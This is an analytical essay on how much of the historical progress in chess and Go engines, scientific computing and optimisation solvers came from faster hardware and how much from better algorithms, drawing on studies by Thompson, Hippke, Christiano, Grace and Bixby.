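Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed the chips for Deep Blue, at first favored speed. In *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, Hsu (1999) recalls that one original aim of an earlier machine, Deep Thought, was to see what would happen if a machine like Belle became a thousand times faster. Hans Berliner, who worked on a rival machine called Hitech, disagreed. In an online exchange (Berliner and Hsu, 1990), he reported that Hitech's rating had risen from 2150 in 1985 to 2413 without any increase in hardware speed. That is a gain of more than 50 points a year from software alone, though it is one developer's account of one program.

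Hsu later moved some way towards Berliner's position. In Deep Blue's first match against Garry Kasparov, in 1996, the score was level after four games, but Kasparov then found the machine's weaknesses and won the last two easily. Hsu concluded that speed was apparently not enough. For the 1997 rematch, the team's first priority was to put as much adjustable chess knowledge as possible onto the chips, and its second was speed.

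The 1997 machine still used an enormous amount of brute force. It had 480 chess chips, each able to search 2 to 2.5 million positions a second, and the whole system sustained about 200 million. A general-purpose computer would have needed up to 40,000 instructions to do one chip's work on a single position.

Much of the rest was insight and built-in knowledge. The roughly 8,000 positional features that Nielsen counted had adjustable weights, some of which the team changed between games. The search was also partly type B. In a typical search of 12 moves, 30 ordinary processors handled the first eight in software and the chips handled the last four. The software examined less than 1% of the positions, but the designers could make it as selective as they liked. It followed forcing lines to a depth of about 40 moves.

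The chips also used a version of Shannon's rule about quiet positions, which programmers call quiescence search. Hsu cites an early measurement in which adding quiescence search improved a program's play as much as searching four moves deeper. Searching four moves deeper can multiply the number of positions by a thousand, while quiescence search multiplies it by two to four. Quiescence search was therefore up to 250 to 500 times as efficient.

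### Sixty years of programs in one regression

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) tried to measure compute's contribution in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*. (Neil Thompson, the first author, is not the Ken Thompson who built Belle.) The paper uses ratings and computing speeds for chess programs from 1957 to 2019. Ratings up to 2006 come from games against people, and later ones from the World Computer Chess Championship, where programs play each other.

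Over the whole period, programs gained an average of 37.6 Elo points a year, while the number of positions they searched per second grew by 38% a year, or about a hundred-million-fold in total. Thompson and colleagues fitted a straight line to rating against the logarithm of compute. Ten times the compute corresponded to 242 more points, or about 73 per doubling, and compute explained 88% of the variation in ratings. The slope is close to the Deep Blue team's planning figure of 200 points for ten times the speed. Hsu believed that more software work could have made Deep Blue two to four times as fast, which would have added 60 to 120 points by the team's figure, but the team worked on chess knowledge instead.

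The same method gave these results in five fields:

| Field | Change with ten times the compute | Variation explained | Data points | Yearly growth in compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 88% | 31 | 38% |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 49% | 104 | 95% |
| Weather prediction, 3 to 7 days ahead | Error smaller by 0.30 to 0.36°F | 73% to 94% | 18 to 22 per forecast length | 51% |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% | 5 | 145% |
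| Oil exploration (BP) | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% | 33 | 70% |

The evidence is much thinner in some fields than in others. For protein folding, Thompson and colleagues reviewed about 200 papers but could extract compute figures for only five systems. For oil, they set out to study four companies but kept only BP, because two had too few data points and Chevron's success rates jumped implausibly between 0 and 100% from year to year. Drilling gets harder as companies use up the easy sites, so they removed the time trend from BP's results before analyzing them, and the 85% applies only to the remaining variation.

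In every field, steady improvement took exponentially growing compute. This holds whatever share of the credit compute deserves.

### What "88% explained" means

The 88% is R², a statistic that compares how widely the ratings scatter around the fitted line with how widely they scatter around their average. A high R² means that compute predicts a program's rating well, here with a typical error of about 180 points. It doesn't mean that compute caused 88% of the improvement.

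In one of the protein experiments, Rosetta@home, a project that borrows volunteers' computers, tried its own method with increasing amounts of compute. Compute explained 77% to 97% of the variation in the results, which is unsurprising, as Thompson and colleagues note, because nothing else was changing. Yet for the hardest proteins, the fitted gain from ten times the compute was only about 0.3 points out of 100. (The paper's text gives 3%, which is still well below 6.7 points.) The 6.7-point figure comes from comparing different teams' systems, including two versions of DeepMind's AlphaFold, which brought new methods as well as more compute. Rosetta's method may benefit less from compute than AlphaFold's, in which case the gain from compute depends on the algorithm.

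Compute and algorithms also improved together in chess, which makes their effects hard to separate. Compute rose so steadily that the calendar year alone explains 88% of its variation. Anything else that improved steadily over those sixty years would also have tracked the ratings closely, and the regression has no separate measure of algorithms, so it can attribute algorithmic gains to compute. Hitech, for example, gained 263 points with no additional compute, though by the fitted line a gain of that size would take about twelve times the compute. In weather prediction, satellites and other instruments improved over the same decades as the supercomputers, so gains from better observations can also be attributed to compute.

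The slope also gives compute's share of the yearly gain. Compute in chess grew by 0.14 powers of ten a year, which at 242 points per power of ten gives 34 of the 37.6 points gained each year, or 90%. The same calculation for Go is approximate, because the ratings start in the 1970s and the compute figures in 1990, but it gives 71 of 84 points a year, or about 85%, even though R² is only 49%. The share and R² therefore measure different things, and both include in compute's contribution any improvement in algorithms that came at the same time.

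Thompson and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they conclude that half or more of all improvement came from compute "and implicitly the algorithm changes needed to harness it". That is a reasonable way to describe how progress happened, but it groups together much of what this comparison is trying to separate. For example, alpha-beta pruning would presumably count towards compute.

### Positions are not a pure measure of hardware

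The chess data measure compute in positions per second, which depends on the program as well as the machine. If a programmer makes the code run twice as fast on the same computer, compute appears to double, although the gain came entirely from software. Adding chess knowledge may slow the program down, so that a better program seems to use less compute.

When AlphaZero beat Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess engines, it searched about 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish searched about 70 million (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). AlphaZero searched almost 900 times fewer positions, but it scored each one with a large neural network, which takes far more arithmetic than Stockfish's scoring formula did, so the difference in compute was much smaller than that ratio suggests.

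### Attempts to isolate the effect of compute

Two quantities that both rise over time will correlate even if neither affects the other. To check for this, Thompson and colleagues also compared changes from one program to the next. If more compute makes programs stronger, larger increases in compute should come with larger increases in rating. In chess, this comparison lowered the estimated gain for ten times the compute from 242 points to 93, and R² from 88% to 3%. In Go, the estimated gain stayed much higher, at 209 points, with an R² of 24%.

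The test is weak, so the drop in chess is less damaging than it looks. Thompson and colleagues point out that developers may take years to make full use of a new machine. Successive programs also often come from different teams. The unexplained part of each change in the chess data is typically about 1,770 points, more than the difference between a club player and a world champion. With that much noise, the test can neither confirm the 242 points nor rule them out.

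The main argument that compute causes improvement rests on experiments in each field. The US weather agency, for example, can let a forecast run for twice as long and see whether it gets better. Organisations also kept paying for bigger machines, which would have made little sense if the extra compute did nothing. Both arguments are convincing evidence that compute helps, and the chess computer Belle's matches against itself support the same conclusion. None of this evidence establishes how much of the historical gain would have happened without better algorithms.

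The chess record sometimes allows a cleaner comparison of hardware and software. In 2008 the best rating on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list jumped by about four years' worth of normal progress. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* attributes the jump to two simultaneous changes. The association moved some programs to a much faster computer, and a new version of the engine Rybka appeared. Two other rating lists kept their old hardware and also recorded big jumps, so Rybka must have caused part of the gain. The average program on the Swedish list gained 120 points at the time, roughly the amount by which the Swedish jump exceeded the others. This suggests that the faster computer contributed about 120 points and Rybka the rest.

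Most of the record has no such control group, and experiments that run modern engines on old computers seem to contradict the 88%. In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, Hippke (2021) estimates that a 2016 engine running on a 1997 home computer could have matched Kasparov.

### Go, where method and compute changed together

Go is harder to search than chess. After each player has made one move, there are 400 possible positions in chess and about 130,000 in Go. Go programs were still far below professional level in 2006, when Monte Carlo tree search brought a large improvement. Early programs using this method played many quick, partly random games from a position to the end, and spent more of them on the moves that had done best so far. They soon reached the level of an advanced amateur, though only on a small nine-by-nine board.

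The new method also made more compute worth buying, because tree search of this type generally benefits from it. Thompson and colleagues describe how the developers of MoGo, one of the first programs to use the method, turned to supercomputers in 2008, and the cost of the hardware behind Go programs rose sharply. The resulting gain came from the insight and the hardware together, and a regression can't separate their contributions.

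AlphaGo combined tree search with neural networks that suggested promising moves and estimated who was winning. DeepMind trained the networks on human games and then on games that the program played against itself. AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1 in 2016. Its successor AlphaGo Zero learned from self-play alone, starting with only the rules, and AlphaZero extended the approach to chess and the Japanese game shogi. These programs needed compute for both training and play, and the amount used for training rose while the amount used during play fell.

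The compute used during play rose sharply and then fell. By Thompson and colleagues' rough count, AlphaGo used about 75 times as many processors against Lee Sedol as Deep Blue had used against Kasparov. Chips had also become about 100 times better, so AlphaGo used about 7,500 times the compute. This may be an underestimate, because they counted each of AlphaGo's TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, as 16 simple processors, though each contains about 65,000 multiplying units. AlphaGo Zero then won all 100 of its games against the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, using only four TPUs to play, compared with 48 for the earlier version. Judged only by the hardware used during play, this looks like almost pure algorithmic progress.

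Training took far more compute than playing matches. For AlphaZero, DeepMind used 5,000 TPUs to generate practice games and another 64 to train the network on them. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish at chess after four hours of training, but the four TPUs it used in matches would have needed about seven months to generate the practice games alone. Earlier programs such as Deep Blue had no comparable stage, and self-play used compute to replace much of the human work that had gone into them. Their developers supplied the chess knowledge by hand, and Silver and colleagues note that experts had refined the scoring formulas of the strongest engines over several decades.

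The Go regression measures compute in operations per second, which leaves out how long a program trained. AlphaGo Zero could therefore be far above the fitted line partly because of compute that the regression doesn't count. So one can't treat the 51% of variation left unexplained in Go as the contribution of algorithms, just as one can't treat the explained 49% as the contribution of compute.

Separating the effects of computation and algorithms would require running the tree-search programs of 2010 on AlphaGo's hardware and training AlphaGo's networks with 2010 compute. Yudkowsky's doubts about 2006 Go methods concern the first combination. The older programs would probably have gained from faster machines, since tree search scales well, but their published ratings don't show where those gains would have stopped.

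## Old chess engines on new computers, new engines on old ones

In chess, unlike Go, people have run experiments that could separate the effects of better hardware from those of better software. Old chess engines still run on modern computers, and people can limit a modern engine to the number of positions that an old computer could have searched.

In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano offered up to $10,000 for a clean experiment of this kind. He wanted to know how easily software improves, because AI systems may one day do AI research and greatly increase the effort that goes into it.

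### Three sources of progress

Christiano attributes progress in chess engines to better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers. Adaptation matters because programmers write for the machines they have. A modern engine, for example, keeps a large table of positions it has already searched. The table saves a lot of work on a machine that searches millions of positions per move, but it wouldn't fit in the memory of an early home computer.

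To measure adaptation, Christiano proposed two matches between an old engine and a new one:

1. Run the old engine on the hardware of its own time, and cut the new engine's compute until the two play equally well.
2. Run the new engine on the hardware of its own time, and raise the old engine's compute until the two play equally well.

Suppose the new engine can match the old engine's play on the old hardware with 1% of that computing power, while the old engine would need 10,000 times the new hardware's computing power to match the new engine's play there. The efficiency multiplier is then 100 at the old level of play and 10,000 at the new one. Better software accounts for a factor of 100, and adaptation to the new hardware accounts for the further factor of 100. The new engine is therefore a scale-dependent improvement. The multiplier measured on old hardware may be too low, because few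 people now write strong engines for slow computers.

Christiano also asked that the engines have only as much memory as the old computer had, and that they preferably play without opening books (stored opening moves) or endgame tables (databases of solved positions with few pieces). He also wanted to exclude knowledge that people had gained by using more compute than the old engine's developers had available, because including it would make human research look more productive than it was.

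### A 2016 engine at 1990s speeds

A year earlier, Hippke's *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020) had slowed down Stockfish 8, a 2016 version of a leading open-source engine, by limiting how many positions it could search. Stockfish 8 scores positions with a hand-written formula rather than a neural network. Hippke had it play 10,000 games against slower copies of itself and older engines. Its rating fell to Kasparov's level of about 2850 at 68 million instructions per second (MIPS), and a 100 MHz 486 processor from 1994 ran at about 70 MIPS. By this estimate, if anyone had known how to write Stockfish 8, a home computer could have matched Kasparov three years before Deep Blue did with its 480 special chips.

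Hippke had previously matched search speeds to years using processors' general instruction speeds, which only roughly predict how fast they run a chess engine. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* instead uses measurements of Stockfish 8 on real processors. It searched 6,200 positions a second on a 75 MHz Pentium from 1995, 127,000 on a Pentium III from 1999, and 71 million on a good home processor from 2021. These measurements moved the estimated year of the hardware needed to reach Kasparov's level from 1994 to 1997. PC engines running on the hardware of their own time didn't reach that level until about 2006, so the hardware overhang was about ten years.

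The dates are approximate. Hippke thinks the speeds assigned to years before 2000 could be wrong by a factor of a few. If speed doubles every two years, an error of a factor of three shifts a date by about three years, which is as large as the difference between the two estimates. A programmer who rewrote Stockfish 8 to suit an old processor could probably make it run several times faster, which would make the date earlier.

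Hippke also measured how playing strength falls with compute, by running Stockfish 8 against a copy with half as much, then halving again, twelve times in all. This table combines the halvings in pairs:

| Positions searched per move | Elo | Points lost from the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3302 | |
| 4.4 million | 3268 | 34 |
| 1.1 million | 3205 | 63 |
| 273,000 | 3030 | 175 |
| 68,000 | 2802 | 228 |
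| 17,000 | 2439 | 363 |
| 4,300 | 1903 | 536 |

The first halving of compute lowered Stockfish 8's rating by 14 points, and the last lowered it by 335. The rule chess programmers often cite, that doubling the compute adds 70 points, holds for Stockfish 8 only in the middle of the range.

Engines with neural networks also gain less from each further tenfold increase in search. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) describes a small AlphaZero-style network trained from scratch in two and a half days on eight graphics processors. Its rating was 2456 with 100 searches per move, each following one line of play to a new position. The next three tenfold increases in searches added 469, 189 and 137 points, bringing it to 3251. Each rating is based on 100 games against Stockfish 13, and the larger searches also did more work in parallel, which can make them less efficient.

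The shape of the curve depends on the engine. Hippke cites a similar test of Houdini 3, an engine from 2013, in which the gain per doubling stayed above 70 points up to about 4 million positions a move, while for Stockfish 8 it fell below 70 at about 1 million. Developers tune their engines for competitions and for the fast games they use in testing, not for a few thousand positions a move. Part of the steep drop at the bottom of the table may therefore reflect the lack of such tuning, which is one form of the adaptation Christiano wanted to measure.

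### Old engines with modern compute

In 2014 the chess writer Albert Silver heard two strong players agree that engines had improved over the past decade only because computers had become faster. He tested this claim in *Komodo 8* (2014) by running that year's top engine, Komodo 8, on a smartphone against Deep Shredder 10, a leading engine from 2006, on a fast desktop PC. Komodo took about 50 times longer to search to the same depth on the phone than on the PC. It won four games and drew two.

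Six games are too few to determine the size of the advantage, and Albert Silver wrote for a company that sells Komodo. Even so, evenly matched players would rarely produce such a score, so the newer program was probably more than 50 times as efficient as the older one at this level of play.

*The future of computer chess* (2025), an October argument on a computer chess forum, included a test with a more extreme handicap. A version of Stockfish from April 2020, which did not yet use a neural network, easily beat Fruit 2.1, a strong engine from 2005, even though Fruit had 1,000 times as much time. Both ran on 2020 hardware. One participant estimated that a single processor core had become less than ten times as fast over those fifteen years.

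*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (Hippke, 2021) gives a more exact measurement by comparing Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. A good home processor searched 10 million positions a second in 2013 and 78 million in 2021, about eight times as many. Stockfish 3 needed about 32 times as much compute to match Stockfish 13 (uncertainty range 30 to 35). The eightfold gain from hardware is three doublings and the 32-fold gain from software is five, so hardware supplied three of the eight doublings in effective compute, or about 38%.

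Hippke instead calculated compute's share in rating points. Giving Stockfish 3 eight times the compute raised its rating by 189 points. That is half of the 379-point gap between the two versions on a public rating list, but only 30% of the 631-point gap in the Stockfish project's own tests. Hippke therefore put compute's share at 30% to 50% and algorithms' share at 50% to 70%. The games lasted 30 seconds or less, and Hippke assumed without testing that the result also holds for slower games.

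Hippke then ran the comparison in the other direction. When Stockfish 3 searched 10 million positions a move, Stockfish 13 needed 375,000 to play equally well, about 27 times fewer (Hippke rounds this to 30). If the multiplier is about 30 in both directions, adaptation to bigger computers contributed very little to the improvement over these eight years. However, this match had only ten games, so the true multiplier could easily be half or twice as large.

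The Stockfish project's measurements, collected in *Useful data*, suggest some adaptation between later versions. In games with ten seconds per player, Stockfish 14 needed about six times as much time as Stockfish 17 to play equally well. In one-minute games it needed about 16 times as much, but that figure is an extrapolation, because Stockfish 14 was still losing with eight times as much time, the largest ratio in the published results.

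More selective search is one likely reason. In a search from the starting position, Stockfish 10 examines about 7 times as many positions as Stockfish 17 to look 20 moves ahead, 21 times as many for 30 moves, and 338 times as many for 49. These ratios show how a small reduction in the positions examined at each move compounds as the search gets deeper, but they don't measure playing strength, because a more selective search can miss good moves.

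### A quarter of a century in one match

To cover a longer period, Hippke used Rebel 6, which was rated 2415 on a 90 MHz Pentium from 1994. Christiano had preferred Fritz, but versions from before 2001 don't work with modern testing software. Stockfish 14 won all 1,000 games in the first run, which made it impossible to estimate the rating gap, since a player who loses every game could be 1,000 points weaker or 3,000. In a second run of 1,911 games against Stockfish 13, with equal compute, Rebel drew 18 and won none, which implies a gap of 941 points, give or take 63.

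Stockfish 13 was rated 3630 with this much compute, so Rebel would be rated 2689, or 274 points more than on the Pentium. Stockfish 13 on a modern computer was rated 1,215 points higher than Rebel on the Pentium. Faster hardware accounted for 274 of those points, and Hippke concluded that 23% of the progress came from compute and 77% from algorithms.

Some of the inputs are doubtful. The ratings of 2415 and 3630 come from different lists, whose scales may not match. Hippke also states that the modern computer searched 17.5 million positions a move, about 200 times as many as the Pentium. But Hippke reports a speed of 1.5 million positions a second and a time limit of about two seconds, which works out to only about 3 million positions a move, or 35 times as many as the Pentium.

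Rebel gained little from each doubling of compute, between about 36 and 53 points. If it kept gaining at that rate, it would need another 18 to 26 doublings to catch Stockfish 13, or between 200,000 and 70 million times its modern compute. Diminishing returns would push that figure higher. Stockfish 13, however, matched Rebel's strength on modern hardware with only about 800 times less compute, searching 20,000 positions a move to Rebel's 16 million. The compute multiplier between the two engines is therefore at least a few hundred times larger at Stockfish's level than at Rebel's. Much of the improvement over 25 years is that newer programs keep getting stronger with amounts of compute that the old program could hardly use.

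The 23% also depends on giving the faster machine to Rebel rather than to Stockfish. Nobody has run Stockfish 13 at the Pentium's speed in this comparison, but Hippke's measurements of Stockfish 8 allow a rough estimate for that version, if one accepts the stated numbers of positions:

| | 90,000 positions a move | 17.5 million positions a move | Gain from compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebel 6 | 2415 | 2689 | 274 |
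| Stockfish 8 | about 2870 | 3302 | about 430 |
| Gain from the program | about 455 | 613 | |

The gain from the top left to the bottom right is 887 points. Compute accounts for 31% of the gain if Rebel gets the faster machine and 49% if Stockfish does. Its Shapley value, the average of its shares in the two orders, is 40%. Hippke's result for Stockfish 13 uses the order that gives compute the smaller share.

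### Why the algorithms' share grows with the time span

Compute's share was up to half over eight years but less than a quarter over 25. Hippke attributes this to diminishing gains from compute. The table of Stockfish 8's ratings shows the pattern when read from the bottom up. The first sixteenfold increase, from 4,300 to 68,000 positions a move, adds 899 points. The next adds 403 and the last only 97.

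Suppose every eight years hardware becomes sixteen times as fast and better algorithms add 400 points, and an engine starts by searching 68,000 positions a move. Over the first eight years, compute adds 403 of 803 points, or half. Over sixteen years, it adds 500 of 1,300, or 38%. After that, the old engine gains hardly anything from faster machines, so compute's share keeps falling as long as algorithms keep improving.

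A modern engine running on older hardware shows the opposite trend. It loses 97 points with the first sixteenfold cut in compute, 403 with the second and 899 with the third, so its strength depends more on compute as the hardware gets older. Hippke's figures for algorithms' share of progress, about 50% over ten years and 78% over 25, therefore apply to old programs on new machines, not to chess progress in general.

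### From rating points to efficiency multipliers

Testing an old engine with enough compute to match a new one can be very expensive, so researchers often estimate the efficiency multiplier from a rating gap instead. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, use this formula for Stockfish:

multiplier = exp(gap / 143)

The gap is the difference in Elo rating between the two versions when they have the same compute. A 99-point lead corresponds to a multiplier of 2, and a 329-point lead to a multiplier of 10. Using this formula and the project's test ratings, Erdil and colleagues estimate that Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year between 2013 and 2024.

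Hippke measured the multiplier between Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13 directly, which provides a check on estimates from rating gaps. The 379-point gap on the public rating list gives a multiplier of about 14, and the 631-point gap in the Stockfish project's own tests gives about 83. Hippke measured 32, which is between the two and corresponds to a gap of about 496 points.

The discrepancy arises partly because the project tests new versions of Stockfish against old ones, and such matches exaggerate gains. Two versions of the same engine share most of their code and evaluate most positions alike. The newer one finds nearly everything the older one does and a little more, so a small improvement decides many games. Developers also select changes that beat the previous version, and some of those changes may help less against other opponents. A public rating list is based on each version's games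 against many engines with different strengths and weaknesses.

The measured gap also depends on the opening positions. In one-minute games, Stockfish 17 led Stockfish 14 by 164 points from deliberately unbalanced openings and by only 72 from more ordinary ones, where far more games end in draws. By the formula, these gaps imply multipliers of 3.1 and 1.7. Both are far below the project's estimate that Stockfish 14 needed about 16 times as much time.

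The constant 143 is also not universal. It closely matches the Stockfish project's finding that a 1% increase in speed is worth 1.43 points in one-minute games. The project measured this with speed-ups of up to 16%, but the formula applies it to differences of tenfold and more. In ten-second games, a 1% increase was worth 2.1 points. A constant based on that figure would be about 211, and the 631-point gap would imply a multiplier of only 20.

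The formula happens to work well for Rebel. It converts the 941-point gap into a multiplier of about 720, close to the 800 that Hippke measured. The formula can give the right order of magnitude, but a precise claim, such as that software has become 83 times as efficient, depends heavily on which engines played each other and how fast.

### Compute inside the software

Comparisons that run old engines on new computers and new engines on old ones count only the compute a program uses while playing. They leave out the compute used to make the program, which is substantial for recent engines.

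In 2020 Stockfish 12 replaced most of its hand-written scoring with a small neural network called an NNUE, the reversed initials of "efficiently updatable neural network". A move usually changes the place of only one or two pieces, so the engine can update the network's previous calculation instead of starting again. When the developers switched off this shortcut in a later version, the engine searched 46% fewer positions a second and lost about 68 points. This algorithmic insight makes a neural network fast enough to use in a search of millions of positions.

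But the network's knowledge comes from training. In a tournament between versions on the same hardware, Stockfish 12 rated 174 points above Stockfish 11, mostly because of the network. This gain is over a third of the 476 points between Stockfish 7 and Stockfish 13. In an engine swap, the whole gain appears as better software.

The training data has grown a great deal since. Stockfish's developers trained the networks for Stockfish 18, released in 2026, on over 100 billion positions scored by Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modeled on AlphaZero that learned by playing against itself. For Stockfish 19, Stockfish's developers (2026) used hundreds of billions of positions and rescored all of them with a strong Leela network. Stockfish thus benefits from another engine's training, much as DistilBERT benefited from BERT's.

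In Braun's experiment, for example, training took about 100 billion searches, as many as the finished engine would use for a million moves at its strongest setting. Renting the computers for the final training run cost only $43.20, but a chess programmer in the mid-1990s could not have afforded that much computation.

Stockfish 13 includes a neural network, so Hippke's comparisons of it with Stockfish 3 and Rebel count the effect of training compute as better algorithms. The ten-year hardware overhang he found for Stockfish 8, which has no neural network, is better evidence for human insight. But even Stockfish 8 owes part of its strength to compute, because its developers played large numbers of test games on volunteers' computers and kept the changes that won.

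Neural networks can also make it hard to express progress as a multiplier. One reply to Christiano gave the example of KataGo, a Go program with a trained network. On a single processor core, looking at just one line of play per move, KataGo ranks as a strong amateur on an online server. Older Go programs couldn't reach that level even on large computing clusters. The reply argued that this gain came from hardware, because the underlying algorithms were fairly old and new hardware had made neural networks practical.

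Endgame tables and memory, which Christiano also wanted to control, had small effects compared with Rebel's 941-point deficit. Hippke played the engine matches without tables and estimated that the largest set, at 140 terabytes, would add about 50 points. In the Stockfish project's tests, a smaller set added about 16 points to the versions before NNUE but only 2.7 to Stockfish 15. Cutting the memory for stored positions from 64 megabytes to 1 lowered Stockfish 15.1's rating by about 48 points in one-minute games.

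The forum argument about Fruit was partly about this hidden compute. Chris Whittington, a chess programmer, objected that large memories and high speeds had made the new software possible, so most of the progress was "hardware enabled". The participant who had cited the match replied that a Stockfish without a neural network would run well on a 2005 computer and beat every engine of that time. But he agreed that hardware had helped people write it, by giving them the internet and letting them test changes in many fast games. Though the two largely agreed about the facts, they differed over whether to credit hardware with an idea that slower computers could run but faster ones help people find.

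In the Stockfish project's tests, Stockfish 18 gained up to 46 points on Stockfish 17, and Stockfish 19, released in September 2026, gained up to 44 more. By the formula of Erdil and colleagues, the two releases together made the engine at most 1.9 times as efficient. That estimate may be too high, because the engine was again playing its own predecessors. On the best hardware, Stockfish 18 can search over 500 million positions a second, two and a half times as many as Deep Blue.

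### How compute can explain both 88% and 23%

Thompson and colleagues found in a regression that compute explains 88% of the variation in chess ratings, which seems to contradict Hippke's 23%. They evidently saw no contradiction, since they cite the estimate that a modern engine on a 1994 PC would have played at Kasparov's level and note that old programs would play much better on modern hardware.

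The two figures measure different things. The regression follows a succession of programs, each running on the hardware of its time. Hippke held one program fixed and changed only its compute. This table compares how much ten times the compute adds in each case:

| | Points for ten times the compute |
|---|---|
| Successive programs, 1957 to 2019 | 242 |
| Belle, playing copies of itself | about 290 |
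| Rebel 6, from a Pentium to a modern computer | about 120 to 180 |
| Stockfish 8, from 4,300 to 68,000 positions a move | about 750 |
| Stockfish 8, from 68,000 to 1.1 million | about 335 |
| Stockfish 8, from 1.1 million to 17.5 million | about 80 |
| Braun's network, from 10,000 to 100,000 searches | 137 |

Stockfish 8's gains fall from about 750 points to about 80 as compute increases. Successive programs kept gaining steadily because programmers replaced engines whose gains had started to flatten. On the fitted line, a 200-fold increase in compute corresponds to about 560 more points, but Rebel, which was not replaced, gained 274.

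The two calculations differ mainly in how they count software improvements that exploit faster computers. The regression attributes to compute any improvement that arrived together with it. Hippke ran a program on a faster computer than it was designed for, so later programmers' work to exploit such computers counts as algorithmic progress.

The two figures also cover different periods. The regression begins in 1957, and for its first decades programs were on the steep part of the curve, where extra compute adds the most. Rebel already had a rating of 2415 before it got any modern compute. The figures would not have to match even if they covered the same programs and years, because 88% measures how well compute predicts ratings and 23% is a share of a particular gain.

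The engine swaps are more informative for forecasting than either percentage. They show that the right program could have matched Kasparov on an ordinary PC in the 1990s, and that programs from the 1990s would lose to today's engines even on today's computers. We can't tell from them whether anybody could have found the right program without the computers that came later.

Chess may also be an unusual case. In another reply to Christiano, someone objected that people study chess because its progress is easy to measure, and that choosing fields this way favours those that improve slowly through many small tricks. In other fields, a single paper may cut the compute needed by many orders of magnitude, or nearly all the progress may come from hardware. Christiano answered that machine learning is also "a slow accumulation of little tricks", and that he knew of very few sudden breakthroughs on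 problems that people already cared about. He agreed that fields differ, and thought the best response was to measure more of them, including factoring large numbers and solving logical puzzles.

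## Evidence from solvers and textbook algorithms

In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) collected records from several fields. Better algorithms contributed roughly 50% to 100% as much as better hardware in those fields, or about a third to a half of the total gain.

The evidence behind that range was very uneven. In this table, chess and Go together make up one of the six domains:

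| Field | Record | Hardware's part |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | About 50 Elo points a year for four decades | About half, from noisy estimates |
| Go | About one rank a year for three decades | About half |
| Physics simulations | Speed-ups listed in a report that argued for more simulation | About half |
| Factoring large numbers | Record length up by 5.5 digits a year | Unclear, because computing power also rose ten-thousand-fold |
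| Integer programming | Speed roughly doubled each year | None (fixed hardware) |
| Satisfiability | Solving time down 19% a year, 2007 to 2011 | Small (similar hardware) |
| Machine learning | Accuracy gains that shrank over time | No estimate |

Measured progress on satisfiability problems depends greatly on who picks the problems. Solving one means finding out whether any choice of values for a formula's true-or-false variables makes the whole formula true. A regular competition runs many solvers, which are general programs for such problems, on similar computers. For practical or handcrafted problems reused in the next contest, the best solving time fell by an average of 19% a year, less than the 29% a year expected from hardware that doubles in speed every two years. João Marques-Silva instead chose problems to illustrate how fast solvers had progressed. The time for one of them fell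 from 1,805 seconds in 1994 to 0.11 seconds in 1996, although it isn't clear what computers he used. Grace therefore trusts competition results more than collections of problems chosen in retrospect.

In the competition data, solving time also fell faster for harder problems. It fell by 24% a year for problems that had taken over 100 seconds, but by only 9% a year for those that had taken less than a second.

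### A 43-million-fold speed-up

The most famous figure in this literature comes from linear programming, a method for finding the best plan when the costs and limits are all simple sums. A manufacturer might use it to decide how much of each product to make from limited materials. The mathematician Martin Grötschel described a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. He attributed this 43-million-fold speed-up to processors that were about 1,000 times faster and algorithms that were about 43,000 times faster. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for 61% of the speed-up.

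In 2010 a council of science advisers to the US president concluded that in many areas better algorithms had increased performance far more than faster processors had. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (2021), Sherry and Thompson object that the council's data came only from linear solvers.

The 82 years is an extrapolation. In *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming* (2017), Robert Bixby, who helped develop the leading solvers CPLEX and Gurobi, describes what appears to be the same problem, with 1,584,000 variables. The 1988 version of CPLEX took 29.8 days to solve it on a Pentium 4 computer in 2002. On the same type of machine, the 1997 version took 1.5 hours and the 2003 version 59 seconds. Multiplying 29.8 days by 1,000, to allow for slower processors in 1988, gives 82 years. The speedup from better algorithms was therefore measured, but the 82 years assumes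 that a 1988 computer could have held the problem in memory, which is doubtful. Koch, Berthold and colleagues report in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (2022) that the largest problem a PC with 512 megabytes could handle in 1999 had about 1.7 million variables.

One problem can also be a poor guide to the rest. In *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation*, Bixby (2012) found that algorithms for a set of linear problems became 3,300 times faster between 1988 and 2004, while machines became 1,600 times faster. This algorithmic speed-up is one-thirteenth of Grötschel's, and algorithms' share of the total speed-up, on a logarithmic scale, is 52% rather than 61%. Grace thinks Grötschel's example was very likely chosen because its speed-up was large.

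*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) points out that even the broader test was designed and analysed by someone who ran Gurobi, which sells solvers, and who therefore had a reason to show a lot of progress. But the paper also notes that tests stop a solver after a maximum time, which understates progress by hiding how slow the older versions were.

### When some answers must be whole numbers

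Many practical plans require whole numbers, since a company can't send out half a truck. Solvers for these integer programs usually begin by ignoring that requirement. If the best plan uses 3.5 trucks, the solver splits the problem in two, one version with at most three trucks and one with at least four, and continues in the same way with each. It drops a branch when even the best fractional plan in that branch is worse than a whole-number plan it already has. This method, called branch and bound, avoids most of an enormous search, as alpha-beta pruning does in chess.

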